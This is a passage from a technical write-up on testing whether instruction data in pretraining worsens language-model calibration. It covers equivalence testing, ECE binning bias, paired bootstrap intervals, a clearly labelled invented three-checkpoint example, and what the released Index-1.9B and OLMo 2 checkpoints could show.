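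Failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for another purpose: it fixes bounds in advance and runs a null test on two samples from the same model. To apply this procedure here, a researcher might declare beforehand that shifts smaller than 0.02 are unimportant, and conclude that instruction data is harmless on a test only if the whole confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Two runs of the same branch would provide the null test. To check that the method detects overconfidence when it is present, the researcher could apply it to a copy of a checkpoint with its logits multiplied by 1.2.

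### Binning bias and the bootstrap

Chance inflates ECE but not the signed gap, because ECE takes absolute values, so random differences between confidence and accuracy add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 images and 15 bins, and found that the standard ECE was systematically well above zero. For a calibrated model tested on all of MMLU with ten equally full bins, the expected ECE is just under 0.01.

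The bias is largest for calibrated models, so it shrinks the apparent difference between a perfectly calibrated checkpoint and a slightly worse one. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions than with bins of equal width. They also recommend an estimator that subtracts the error expected from chance. Siegert tested a similar correction for the reliability term on sets of 250 artificial forecasts. The true value was 0.034, and on average the uncorrected estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected one 0.0012 too low.

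A paired bootstrap can estimate the standard error of a difference in ECE, which has no simple formula. The researcher draws 14,042 questions from MMLU at random with replacement, computes the ECE of both checkpoints on the same draw, and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. If the test includes several wordings of each question, drawing a question should include all of its wordings. The interval covers only the noise from the questions, so it cannot replace repeated training runs.

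### An invented example with three checkpoints

In this example with invented numbers, three checkpoints answer MMLU, each using only three levels of confidence. One is from before the decay, one from the plain branch and one from an instruction branch. Each cell gives confidence, then accuracy.

| Share of questions | Before decay | Decayed, plain | Decayed, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.34 | 0.45, 0.38 |
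| 40% | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.65, 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.80, 0.66 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.80 |

The measures follow from these values. The fitted temperatures assume that each checkpoint splits its remaining probability evenly among the other three options.

| Measure | Before decay | Decayed, plain | Decayed, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.620 |
| Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.484 | 0.528 |
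| Signed gap | +0.080 | +0.016 | +0.092 |
| ECE | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| Reliability | 0.0075 | 0.0003 | 0.0088 |
| Resolution | 0.0173 | 0.0258 | 0.0236 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2436 | 0.2497 | 0.2492 |
| Brier score | 0.2338 | 0.2242 | 0.2344 |
| Fitted temperature | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

The plain branch separates two large, opposing changes. The decay phase cut the ECE by 0.064, and the instruction data raised it by 0.076. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show just the net rise, from 0.080 to 0.092. Comparing Trinity Large's two released checkpoints could hide opposing changes in the same way.

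The instruction data raised accuracy by 0.044, which alone would have left the model underconfident, but confidence rose by 0.12. Resolution hardly fell, so the model's confidence still separated likely errors from likely successes almost as well as before. Dividing its logits by 1.36 would reduce its ECE to about 0.008. In this example, the instruction data mostly sharpened the probabilities.

Three checkpoints are not enough to identify the cause of the sharpening, which might be the question-and-answer form or synthetic answers with little variety. Only the prose control could separate these two explanations. One run of each branch also could not rule out an unusual data order as the cause.

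### From results to causes

The full set of branches and tests would distinguish more explanations.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The plain branch is better calibrated than the constant one | Learning-rate decay |
| The gap grows with the share of instruction data, and the prose control matches the plain branch | The form of the data |
| The gap grows equally in the 7 percent branch and the prose control | The added content, or synthetic text with little variety |
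| Accuracy on exam questions changes and average confidence does not | Exam practice |
| Web text shows errors only just after bare questions | A mixture of web and chat predictions |
| The gap changes only when the prompt has a chat template | The prompt format |
| The model is calibrated on training chats and overconfident on new ones | Memorisation |
| Sampled answers become longer and underconfident | Reasoning before the answer |

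Several of these could occur together. If exam practice raised accuracy while low variety raised confidence, the ECE might stay the same, and either change would be visible only in the separate figures for accuracy and confidence.

### What Index-1.9B could settle now

Bilibili's three released checkpoints roughly match the three in the invented example. Li and colleagues also released their evaluation code, so measuring the calibration of all three would take little more than running the tests above.

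Comparing Pure with Base would show the direction and size of any difference in calibration on each test, and whether a single temperature removes it. Base scored 6.3 points higher than Pure on MMLU, so its signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) would be larger than Pure's only if its average confidence were more than 6.3 points higher. Li and colleagues used five solved examples in their MMLU prompts. A calibration test should also try prompts without them.

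If the confidence interval for the difference between the two versions lay within 0.02 of zero on every test, it would be hard to defend the claim that instruction data generally ruins a base model's calibration. A clear difference would be harder to interpret, because there is only one run of each version. The three OLMo 2 1B runs could roughly show how much calibration varies by chance in a model of similar size.

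The released checkpoints could not separate the effect of the instruction format from that of its content, because Bilibili did not train a control model on the same content written as prose. They also could not show how the effect depends on the amount of instruction data, because the share in Base is unknown. Exam practice could also explain differences on the benchmarks, particularly HellaSwag. Comparing Pure with the constant-rate checkpoint would not isolate the effect of learning-rate decay either, because Pure trained on more and better text after that checkpoint.

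Researchers could train new branches from Bilibili's constant-rate checkpoint, but Li and colleagues don't mention releasing the training corpus, so the ordinary text would have to come from elsewhere. OLMo 2 is a better starting point. Branching its 7-billion-parameter version into a few runs with instruction data and a few without would already provide more evidence than the Index checkpoints can.
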